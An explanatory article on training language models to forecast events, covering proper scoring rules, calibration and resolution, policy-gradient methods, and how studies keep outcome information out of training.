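# Training language models to forecast with policy gradients and proper scoring rules

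## What is a good probability forecast, and how is it scored?

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. When people ask it about the future, the useful answer is usually a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained language models to give such answers. They had the models forecast events whose outcomes the researchers already knew, scored each forecast against the outcome, and adjusted the models to make better-scoring answers more likely. They took the scores from earlier work in meteorology and statistics on grading probabilities, and the adjustment method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

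Models learn to forecast from resolved questions, whose outcomes are known today but were unknown on the date from which the model must forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether André Ventura would win the runoff of Portugal's presidential election on 8 February 2026. He lost to António José Seguro, who took about two thirds of the vote. A model can still make a genuine forecast on this question if it sees only what was available on some date before the vote and has no memory of the result. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes how little work it takes to label such questions, since the answers become known with time and nobody has to write them.

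People want honest probabilities because they act differently on a 5% risk than on a 40% one. The most common way of training models to reason discourages honest probabilities because it gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a mistake. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) argues that this encourages overconfident guessing, a serious fault in fields such as health care and law. Meanwhile, AI forecasts have become good enough to use. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports, the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which was far from statistically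 significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding forecasting record.

### Scores that reward honesty

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about forecasters who played the system. If the official score favoured certain kinds of forecast, a forecaster could do better by studying the score than by studying the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that left no room for this. In its modern form, for a question with a yes-or-no answer, let $p$ be the forecast probability of Yes and let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

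$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2 .$$

Lower is better. The score runs from 0 for a confident forecast that came true to 1 for a confident forecast that did not. (Brier added up the squared errors for Yes and for No, so his own figures are twice the modern ones.) The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

$$\text{log score} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) .$$

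For the log score, higher is better, and 0 is perfect. On the Ventura question, a forecast of 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of −0.22 (with natural logarithms), and a forecast of 0.6 has 0.36 and −0.92. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but a log score of minus infinity. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) warns that authors disagree about signs. Some flip the log score so that lower is better. Training maximizes the reward, so the reward is either the negative of the Brier score or the log score as written above.

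Both scores are *strictly proper*. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that he or she really believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose the event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big]} = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) .$$

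The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p=q$.

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, all due to the event's uncertainty. Reporting 0.9 gives $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$. The extra 0.04 is the squared error of the report, $(0.9-0.7)^2$. Reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25, because overestimating and underestimating the probability by the same amount raise the expected score equally.

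Not every sensible-looking score has this property. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome, for example, does not. If an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.30. A forecaster minimizing this penalty would therefore claim certainty about every event more likely than not, and a model trained on it would learn to do the same. The log score does have the property. For the same event, its expected value falls from −0.61 at the honest report to −0.76 at 0.9. Many other scores are also strictly proper, including the spherical score and the beta family.

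Nobody observes the "true probability" of an election, but the proof also holds if $q$ is what the forecaster believes on the available evidence. This is why Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such rules as encouraging honesty. However, the guarantee concerns expected scores, so on a single outcome an honest forecast can score worse than a reckless one. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a fair die. The right probability for a six is 1/6. If a six comes up, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.69, while a reckless forecast of 1.0 has a perfect 0. Over many rolls, the honest forecaster averages 0.14 and the reckless one 0.83. Evaluating a forecaster or training a model therefore requires a large number of questions.

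### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

An average score puts two different virtues into one number. One is calibration: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 80%, about 80% should happen. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the $N$ forecasts into bins of similar probability, commonly ten. In each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ forecasts, take the gap between the average forecast $\bar p_b$ and the fraction of events that happened $\bar y_b$, and average the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

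$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\big| .$$

The other quality is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, halving every probability from a well-calibrated forecaster would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

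An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Of 100 events, 40 happen. A forecaster says 0.8 for 40 of the events, of which 28 happen, and 0.1 for the other 60, of which 12 happen. The observed frequencies are 0.7 and 0.2, so this forecaster is too extreme at both ends. We can compare these forecasts with the same forecasts corrected to 0.7 and 0.2, and with a forecast of 0.4 for every event.

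| Forecasts | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Corrected to 0.7 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The last row is the base-rate forecast, which assigns every event the overall frequency as its probability. It is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it gives the same answer to every question. Meteorologists, who call calibrated forecasts "reliable", have long known this. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores (2008)* makes the general point that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they need not carry any information.

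A low calibration error on its own is weak evidence of good forecasting on real questions too. In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, 28.5% of 965 questions resolved Yes; in the training set, 27.0% did. A forecaster who gave the training rate, 0.27, for every test question would have an ECE of 0.015 and a Brier score of 0.204. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an ECE of 0.110 before any forecasting training, about seven times as high. Yet its Brier score was better, at 0.186, because it tended to give higher probabilities to the questions that resolved Yes (its AUC was 0.72).

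A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the parts exactly. Suppose the forecaster uses a limited set of values $p_k$, each on $n_k$ occasions, and the event happens in a fraction $\bar y_k$ of those occasions and in a fraction $\bar y$ of all $N$. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

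Reliability is, confusingly, a penalty: it is zero for a calibrated forecaster and grows with miscalibration. Resolution is the credit for sorting events into groups that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so Brier scores from two different question sets are not directly comparable. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that each part is also a simple difference between scores, and the table above contains all of them. Correcting the first forecaster's numbers improves the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.18, so reliability is 0.01. The corrected forecasts beat the base rate by 0.24 − 0.18, so resolution is 0.06. Uncertainty is the base-rate forecaster's own score, 0.24. (When forecasts take many values and an analyst groups them into bins, the three parts no longer add up exactly.)

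Separating reliability from resolution matters when judging a trained model because problems with each have different remedies. Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability after the fact but cannot improve resolution. Improving resolution requires better evidence or better use of it. If training lowers a model's Brier score only by improving reliability, a simple adjustment fitted to its past forecasts might have done as well for much less money.

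ECE can also be low when forecasts are miscalibrated, because forecasts that are too high and too low can cancel within a bin. They can cancel across subjects too, so a model with a low overall ECE may be overconfident about elections and underconfident about prices. A calibration measurement therefore applies only to the set of questions used to compute it.

### From a score to a training signal

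The most direct way to learn from outcomes is supervised training by log-likelihood. The model reads a question and computes a probability for each answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the log of the probability of the answer that turned out to be true. This log probability is the log score, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that optimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method of statistical estimation. A *supervised forecaster* is a model, or the answer part of a model, fitted this way.

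Many recent models write out some reasoning, often hundreds of words, before giving a probability. Researchers describe how these models are trained using terms from reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over all the texts it might write in reply to a question. A *rollout* is one text sampled from that distribution, including the reasoning and the final forecast. The *reward* is the number assigned to the rollout, here a proper score of the final forecast, computed once the outcome is known.

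A *policy gradient* is a method that samples rollouts and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Its basic form, called REINFORCE, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,(R(\tau)-b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\big] .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected reward, $\tau$ for a rollout, $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the model writes it, and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the rollout more likely. The factor in front sets how far to move the parameters, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

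The number $b$ is the *baseline*, an estimate of the reward to expect on this question. Suppose the model answers the Ventura question four times, with forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Ventura lost, so with the Brier score the rewards are −0.01, −0.04, −0.09 and −0.36. Because all four are negative, an update with no baseline would push down the probability of every rollout, including the good ones. Subtracting their mean, −0.125, leaves +0.115, +0.085, +0.035 and −0.235, so the update makes the first three rollouts more likely and the fourth less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the rollout leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts must still sum to one. It reduces the noise in the update, which is large in forecasting because the rewards depend on how the event turned out. If Ventura had won, the same procedure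 would have made the 0.6 forecast more likely.

The algorithms in common use differ mainly in where they get the baseline. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares three of them. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model to predict the reward, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same question, and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses the mean of the whole group. In its standard form, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can damage calibration. ReMax uses the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. RLOO and GRPO give every token in a rollout the same credit, so a sound argument and a careless one get equal credit if they end in the same forecast.

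## Why use a policy gradient instead of fitting outcomes by log-likelihood?

Supervised training by log-likelihood maximizes the log score, so it already rewards honest probabilities, without rollouts, baselines or the noise of a policy gradient. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues train a model by policy gradient with the log score as the reward. They note that maximizing this reward in expectation amounts to maximizing the log-likelihood of the outcomes, given the information available to the model at the time, but hold that their method still differs from supervised training because it works on sampled reasoning. How much this difference matters depends on where in the model's output the forecast is read and what the model does before giving it.

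### Three ways to read a forecast

One way to get a forecast on the Ventura question is to ask the model for Yes or No and read the probability it assigns to the token "Yes" before it picks an answer. This probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so we can compute the gradient of its logarithm exactly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model this way to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark, using the negative log probability of the right label as the loss. It uses reinforcement learning only when the model must also write out its reasons.

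A second way to get a forecast is to read a number in the model's text, such as "20%". Users see this number, but it is hard to train by log-likelihood, which needs an observed target, because nobody observes the right number. One could train the model to write "100%" for events that happened and "0%" for events that did not. The log-likelihood would then be highest when the model wrote "100%" as often as such events happen, so every forecast would be extreme and only the frequency of "100%" answers would be calibrated.

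The alternative is to score the probability the model writes against the outcome. Because the model writes this number as text, a small change in the parameters makes it slightly more likely to write "21" but doesn't turn a 20 into a 21. A policy gradient can handle this, since it needs only sampled forecasts and their scores.

Sampling is avoidable if the model chooses from a short list of numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let the model write a whole number from 0 to $N$, with $N$ equal to 100 or 9. If $w_i$ is the probability that it writes $i$, their "tokenized Brier score" is

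$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i \left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the model writes 20 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4, and the event does not happen. The score is then 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.168, which is the expected Brier score of the written number. A policy gradient would estimate this from samples, but here the model computes all the probabilities $w_i$ in one step, so the gradient is exact. If the event has probability $q$, the expected score is $\sum_i w_i (q-i/N)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when the model always writes the number nearest to $q$. Li and colleagues call the score proper in this sense.

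They used it to train models to state confidence in their own answers to multi-step questions, which is a different task from forecasting. A proper score with an exact gradient did not guarantee calibration, even on held-out questions from the training dataset. On those questions, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.480 to 0.041, but that of Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 0.631 to 0.421.

The third way is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it answers Yes. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that any model that reasons before answering has some probability of answering Yes, even if no single token's probability equals it. Computing that probability exactly would require summing over every text the model might write. They describe reinforcement learning on such problems as a workaround for this obstacle and argue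 that likelihood would be the better objective.

The workaround suits forecasting poorly because, like the absolute-difference score, it rewards certainty. If each sampled answer earns a reward of 1 when it matches the outcome, the expected reward is how often the model gives the matching answer. For an event with a probability of 0.7, always answering Yes earns 0.7 on average, while answering Yes 70% of the time earns 0.58.

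Tajwar and colleagues average the update over only the successful rollouts, rather than all of them. As the number of rollouts grows, the update approaches the gradient of the logarithm of the success frequency, instead of the gradient of the frequency itself. They developed the method for problems with one correct answer, such as mathematics. In forecasting, a few rollouts would only partly correct the fault. For example, the best policy for a 70% event under the objective that four rollouts can estimate is still to answer Yes about 80% of the time.

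### The gradient for a model that reasons

Now suppose that the model first writes some reasoning $z$ about a question $x$, and that the forecast is the probability of the answer token that follows. Once the outcome $y$ is known, the natural objective is the expected log score:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z).$$

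The parameters appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the result is again an average over sampled reasoning:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\underbrace{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}_{\text{policy gradient on the reasoning}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)}_{\text{supervised gradient on the answer}}\Big].$$

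*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derived this gradient to train models on mathematics, including long proofs that no program can easily check. If there is no reasoning, the first term disappears and ordinary supervised training remains. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model does not need to sample an answer, because the probability of the right answer can be computed directly after each piece of reasoning. That probability supplies both the reward in the first term and the gradient in the second.

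Suppose the model produces two rollouts on the Ventura question, giving Yes a probability of 0.1 after the first piece of reasoning and 0.6 after the second. Ventura lost, so the log scores are −0.11 and −0.92, with a mean of −0.51. With that mean as the baseline, the first term makes the first piece of reasoning more likely and the second less likely, with weights of about +0.41 and −0.41. The supervised term instead raises the probability of No after both pieces of reasoning, including the reasoning that led to the worse forecast.

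The policy-gradient term explores in the sense that it learns by comparing different rollouts. If no rollout for a question about a runoff election includes checking the polls, the update gives no credit to checking them. The supervised term exploits the reasoning already sampled by fitting the answer to the outcome. Its gradient is exact for a given piece of reasoning, so training can follow it more easily than the policy gradient, even when better reasoning would help more.

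One can also train the reasoning alone. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) had a model write a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. They rewarded the thought by how much it raised the log probability of the true token, compared with a slowly updated copy of the model that did not think first. They applied the gradient only to the tokens of the thought. The copy's log probability does not depend on which thought the model sampled, so it works as a baseline. Subtracting it also makes the reward positive if thinking helped and negative if it hurt.

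The objective $J$ averages the logarithms of the probabilities from separate rollouts, whereas the log-likelihood of the whole model is the logarithm of their average. In the Ventura example, the two rollouts gave No probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Averaging their logarithms gives −0.51, while the logarithm of their average, 0.65, is −0.43. By Jensen's inequality, $J$ is always lower than the log-likelihood unless every piece of reasoning leads to the same probability. Tang and colleagues narrow the gap by averaging the probabilities of several rollouts before taking the logarithm. $J$ scores each rollout's forecast separately, so training makes each forecast honest. Their version makes the average honest instead, and the individual forecasts may be too extreme.

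Earlier work tried to maximize the log-likelihood of the whole model directly. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) starts with reasoning that the model writes when given hints about the correct answer, then trains on reasoning that reaches that answer. The method assumes that good reasoning leaves no ambiguity about the answer. This is reasonable for arithmetic but wrong for most forecasting questions, where good reasoning may lead to a probability of 60%. Reasoning written with knowledge of the outcome also relies on hindsight. Hiding the outcome does not fully solve this problem. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single realized outcome can also encourage reasoning that rationalizes it.

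### Where exploration is needed

Reinforcement learning usually needs exploration because a system sees the results only of what it actually did. Forecasts are different. Ventura lost whatever the model wrote about him, so after the election anyone can score a forecast of 0.2, and also 0.05, 0.9 or any other number, whether or not the model ever wrote it. There is nothing to discover by trying out different reports. When a training method samples written numbers, it does so only to estimate a gradient, and a sum over a short list of numbers gives that gradient exactly. (A published forecast of an open question can influence the event, for instance by changing turnout. A forecast made today about a resolved question cannot.)

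Forecasting requires exploration only in reasoning and gathering evidence. Each search changes what the model reads next, and each argument changes what it writes next, so there are far too many possible combinations to sum over. The model has to try some of them, because we can't know what probability it would give after reading the runoff polls, for example, until it has read them.

In other tasks, the model must also explore which answer to choose. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes small models built to make routine decisions, such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a letter from a court. If the model sends the letter to the wrong unit, the office learns that this unit was wrong but not which one was right, so there is no complete outcome to score the model's probabilities against.

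A simple reward nevertheless recovers a proper score from such partial feedback. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the model gives to option $a$, and let $c_a$ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is not. The model samples an option and receives the reward $c_a-p_a$, with $p_a$ in the reward treated as a fixed number. On average, the REINFORCE update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[(c_a-p_a)\nabla\log p_a\big]=\sum_a (c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a (p_a-c_a)^2 .$$

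The sum on the right is the original Brier score, summed over all the options, so the update does gradient descent on half that score. Antunes and colleagues credit this observation to Anthony Maio, who built a small open model with such a reward. For a yes-or-no question, half of the sum is the modern Brier score.

Suppose the model gives three units probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the letter belongs to the second. Choosing the first gives a reward of −0.5, the second +0.7 and the third −0.2. The office can compute each reward from the result of the chosen unit alone. Unlike a baseline, the subtracted $p_a$ depends on the choice, so it changes the average direction of the update. Without it, the update would follow $\sum_a c_a\nabla p_a$, which raises accuracy and pushes the model towards certainty.

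When training data has known labels, Antunes and colleagues apply proper scoring rules directly instead of sampling, because this reaches the same optimum without the noise. A resolved question also has a known label, so their argument against reinforcement learning applies fully to the final probability, but not to the reasoning that comes before it.

### From fitted outcomes to policy gradients

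Supervised training on selected reasoning was an intermediate step between the two methods. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues write that earlier work had mostly asked models for predictions without reasons. For each training question and forecast date, they generated 16 pieces of reasoning, each with a forecast, from two sets of news articles, four prompts and two models. They kept those whose forecasts had a better Brier score than the human crowd. Of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, 13,253 passed all their filters, and they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent.

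Training only on forecasts that beat the crowd's introduces hindsight, because the outcome determines which forecasts are selected. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the crowd forecasts 0.7. If the event happens, only forecasts above 0.7 beat the crowd's, and 0.99 beats it by more than 0.75 does. If the event doesn't happen, only forecasts below 0.7 beat it. The correct forecast of 0.7 is therefore never selected. Halawi and colleagues saw that this could cause overconfidence, so they discarded forecasts more than 0.15 away from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's. For example, if the model forecast 0.84 and the crowd forecast 0.70, the training target was 0.77. This made training depend on human forecasts, which many questions don't have.

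The full system in "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" combined three forecasts from a fine-tuned model with three from an untuned one. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. The score was 0.186 with only untuned models, and 0.206 with only untuned models and no news retrieval. Retrieval therefore improved the score almost three times as much as fine-tuning on better reasoning did.

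Imitation is still in use, often with a larger model as the teacher. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the forecasting work of a 235-billion-parameter one. On 230 held-out events, the smaller model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749. Its search tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast, so imitation can evidently change how a model gathers evidence. The forecasts were still poor. On yes-or-no questions the trained model scored 0.539, which is worse than always saying 50% would have scored (0.5 on Brier's original scale or 0.25 on the modern one).

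Other projects train a model by imitation before applying a policy gradient. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned to imitate the reasoning of Grok-3-mini, a commercial model, and was then trained with GRPO. Collecting Grok-3-mini's reasoning on 10,000 questions cost $15. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a model first imitates recorded forecasting sessions on 1,646 questions, then trains with reinforcement learning on 680 questions, with four rollouts for each.

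A method based on pairs of forecasts came between imitation and policy gradients. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had a model answer each question until it had two different forecasts, then ranked the two by their distance from the outcome. If the event did not happen, 4% ranked above 8%. They collected pairs for 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and trained the model on them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text of each pair more likely relative to the other. This method needs no human reasoning or crowd forecasts, and the model learns from the worse text as well as the better one.

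The method improved the Brier scores of two 14-billion-parameter models on 2,300 later questions. Phi-4 went from 0.221 to 0.200, and a small DeepSeek-R1 model from 0.212 to 0.197. To check whether the models had just picked up news from the training texts, control versions were trained on the same pairs with the preferred answer chosen at random. The Phi-4 control scored 0.214 and the DeepSeek-R1 control 0.212, so most of the gain came from the outcomes.

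However, ranking ignores the size of the errors, so it can reward overconfidence that a proper score would penalize on average. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the two forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9. The overconfident forecast wins the ranking whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Under the Brier score, it would gain only 0.08 in those cases and lose 0.32 in the others. After training, the DeepSeek model had very good forecasts (a Brier score below 0.05) on 33% of questions, up from 23%, and very bad ones (above 0.5) on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. The good forecasts more than made up for the bad, but both increases are what one would expect if the model had become more overconfident and moved its forecasts towards the extremes.

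A few months later, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) moved to policy gradients in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, keeping DPO for comparison. A program extracts the written probability from each rollout, and the reward is the negative of its Brier score, so an error of 0.9 now lowers the reward 81 times as much as an error of 0.1. The rollouts also come from the current model, whereas the DPO pairs had all come from the model before any training.

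### The case for supervised training

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) first presents and then answers a general argument that sampling is wasted effort because a model that samples its own outputs creates no new information about the task. In forecasting, a yes-or-no question yields at most one bit of information about the world, whether the model answers it once or a hundred times. A supervised forecaster gets the same bit with less noise.

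Swamy and colleagues reply that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Training can then fit a simple checker to data such as human preferences and search only among models that score well on it, which takes less data than searching among all possible models. This argument applies only partly to forecasting, where the checker is a known formula and doesn't have to be learned. The formula scores only the final number, and that score is a poor measure of the reasoning, since a sound argument for 70% will look mistaken three times in ten.

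A stronger reason to use a policy gradient is that rollouts show which of the model's own searches and arguments tend to end in forecasts that score well. A dataset of questions and outcomes doesn't include this information. Halawi and colleagues obtained some of it by generating 16 candidates and selecting among them, while policy-gradient training keeps collecting it as the model changes.

The advantage of a policy gradient depends on how much the model has to find out before it answers. When the model already has all the evidence and there are few possible answers, supervised training is hard to beat. Antunes and colleagues trained a model this way to sort legal documents into 28 types. It agreed with labels from a larger language model on 91% of 9,092 test documents, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011. Even in forecasting, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*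 describes a case where using a separate statistical model to adjust forecasts afterwards worked better than training a language model specifically to forecast.

A policy gradient also does not guarantee that the model will use its reasoning. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded log-likelihood on long answers, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing and training became effectively supervised.

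A fair test of a policy gradient compares it with a supervised forecaster fitted to the same questions and articles. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues compared their trained model with the untrained one, the median of seven untrained forecasts, and a model seven times larger. The trained model forecast better each time, which they attribute to the training objective. But they did not include a model fitted to the same 5,120 outcomes by log-likelihood. Their results show that learning from outcomes helped, but not how much of the gain required a policy gradient.

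## How is a language model trained on questions that have already been resolved?

When a language model is trained on resolved questions, it sees each question as it stood on some earlier date, with news from before that date only. *Forecasting with RL*, from Thinking Machines, is a recipe for a small training run that anyone can copy on Tinker, the company's service for training models.

### One run, step by step

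The recipe starts from 1,200 records of prediction markets, each describing an event at one moment. One event can include several markets. For instance, a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid in July 2025 had one market for each team and one for a tie. Each market becomes its own yes-or-no question, for a total of 5,232. Projects that need more questions than the markets supply use a language model to write them from news articles.

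The next step is to choose the forecast date. The recipe uses the earliest record of each market, when forecasters knew least. For the Real Madrid question, that was around noon on 8 July, the day before the match. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues instead draw a random moment between a market's opening and its scheduled close, so the model practises on both long and short horizons. If the event happens before the scheduled close, a date drawn this way could fall after it, unless the researchers drop such cases.

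The prompt then supplies evidence from before that date. For the Real Madrid question, it contains six summaries of background articles, including one on the Paris team's very successful season. It also gives the closing time and the rule for resolving the question. It leaves out the market price, which the model could otherwise copy.

The model writes 32 replies to the question, and a program looks for a forecast between 0 and 1 in each. The reward is one minus the Brier score. Real Madrid did not win, so a forecast of 0.3 earns 0.91 and a forecast of 0.6 earns 0.64. A reply with no valid number earns 0, the same as a fully confident forecast that turns out wrong. The policy gradient then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The recipe updates the model after every 16 questions, so 128 updates cover the 1,024 training questions twice.

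The Brier scores of two open-weight models fell on 256 later questions, from 0.200 to 0.171 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.205 to 0.153 for GLM-5.3. Always predicting the training set's base rate would have scored 0.229. The scores varied by as much as 0.036 from one check to the next during training, so Qwen's gain is less certain than GLM's. The questions are also not independent, since at most one of the three markets on a match can resolve Yes. Thinking Machines doesn't report calibration error, so it is unclear whether the models became better calibrated, better at discrimination, or both.

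### Keeping later information out

This training fails if the model has access to the outcome. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes *feature leakage*, where later information gets into the prompt, from *parametric leakage*, where the outcome was already in the model's pretraining text. Both make test results look too good. Leakage can also harm training, because the model earns its highest rewards by recognizing the leaked information and answering 0% or 100%. It may keep giving such extreme answers on open questions, where no outcome is available to leak.

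Researchers usually guard against leaks in the prompt by filtering news by date. Turtel and colleagues could filter headlines only by day, so they excluded everything from the forecast day onward. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues froze a collection of news articles at the forecast date, discarded any article with a missing or unclear date, and generated each question from the earlier articles alone. The last step matters because a question can itself be a leak. For example, nobody would ask in March whether a minister will resign over a letter that came out in April. Date filters can still miss leaks because a website can edit an article and keep its original date. Levy avoided this problem in one experiment by letting models read only revisions of Wikipedia pages saved before the forecast date.

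To prevent a model from recalling outcomes it has already seen, researchers choose events from after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends. In *Future-as-Label*, every training event resolved after that date. This is less certain for the Tinker recipe, because the only evidence for Qwen3.8's cutoff is that the model reportedly outputs "early 2025" when asked.

Training questions can also leak information about test questions. A model trained on the result of a November election can use it to answer a related test question asked in October. The strictest remedy is to train only on events that ended before the first test forecast, as Turtel and colleagues did in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The Tinker recipe does the same with a dividing date of 20 October 2025. It drops the 49 events that opened before that date and closed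 after it, and puts all markets on the same event in the same set. *Future-as-Label* separates only the forecast dates, with training forecasts running to 30 January 2025 and test forecasts beginning on 1 February. Some of its forecasts are for events several weeks away, so some training outcomes may be later than the first test forecasts.

Nobody has measured how much it matters to separate training and test questions by time. Levy, whose thesis did not do this, regrets the omission but says the separation has made no difference to results in later work.

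### A small model against o1

For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They used about 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and later added 100,000 generated by a proprietary system from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that markets forecasting models. Three of the paper's five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, as do all four who wrote *Future-as-Label*, so the company has a commercial interest in both sets of results.

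Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question once, in date order. They found that further passes caused severe overfitting because the model had already learned how the events turned out. They compared DPO with three policy-gradient methods: standard GRPO, GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation, and ReMax. Their version of ReMax uses a separately trained estimate of the reward as its baseline, instead of the reward for the model's most probable answer.

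The first version of the paper used a test set of about 3,300 Polymarket questions, and the version published in November 2025 used 1,265. On the larger set, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.214. After training on the 10,000 Polymarket questions, the score was 0.197 with ReMax, 0.205 with DPO, 0.206 with modified GRPO and 0.210 with standard GRPO.

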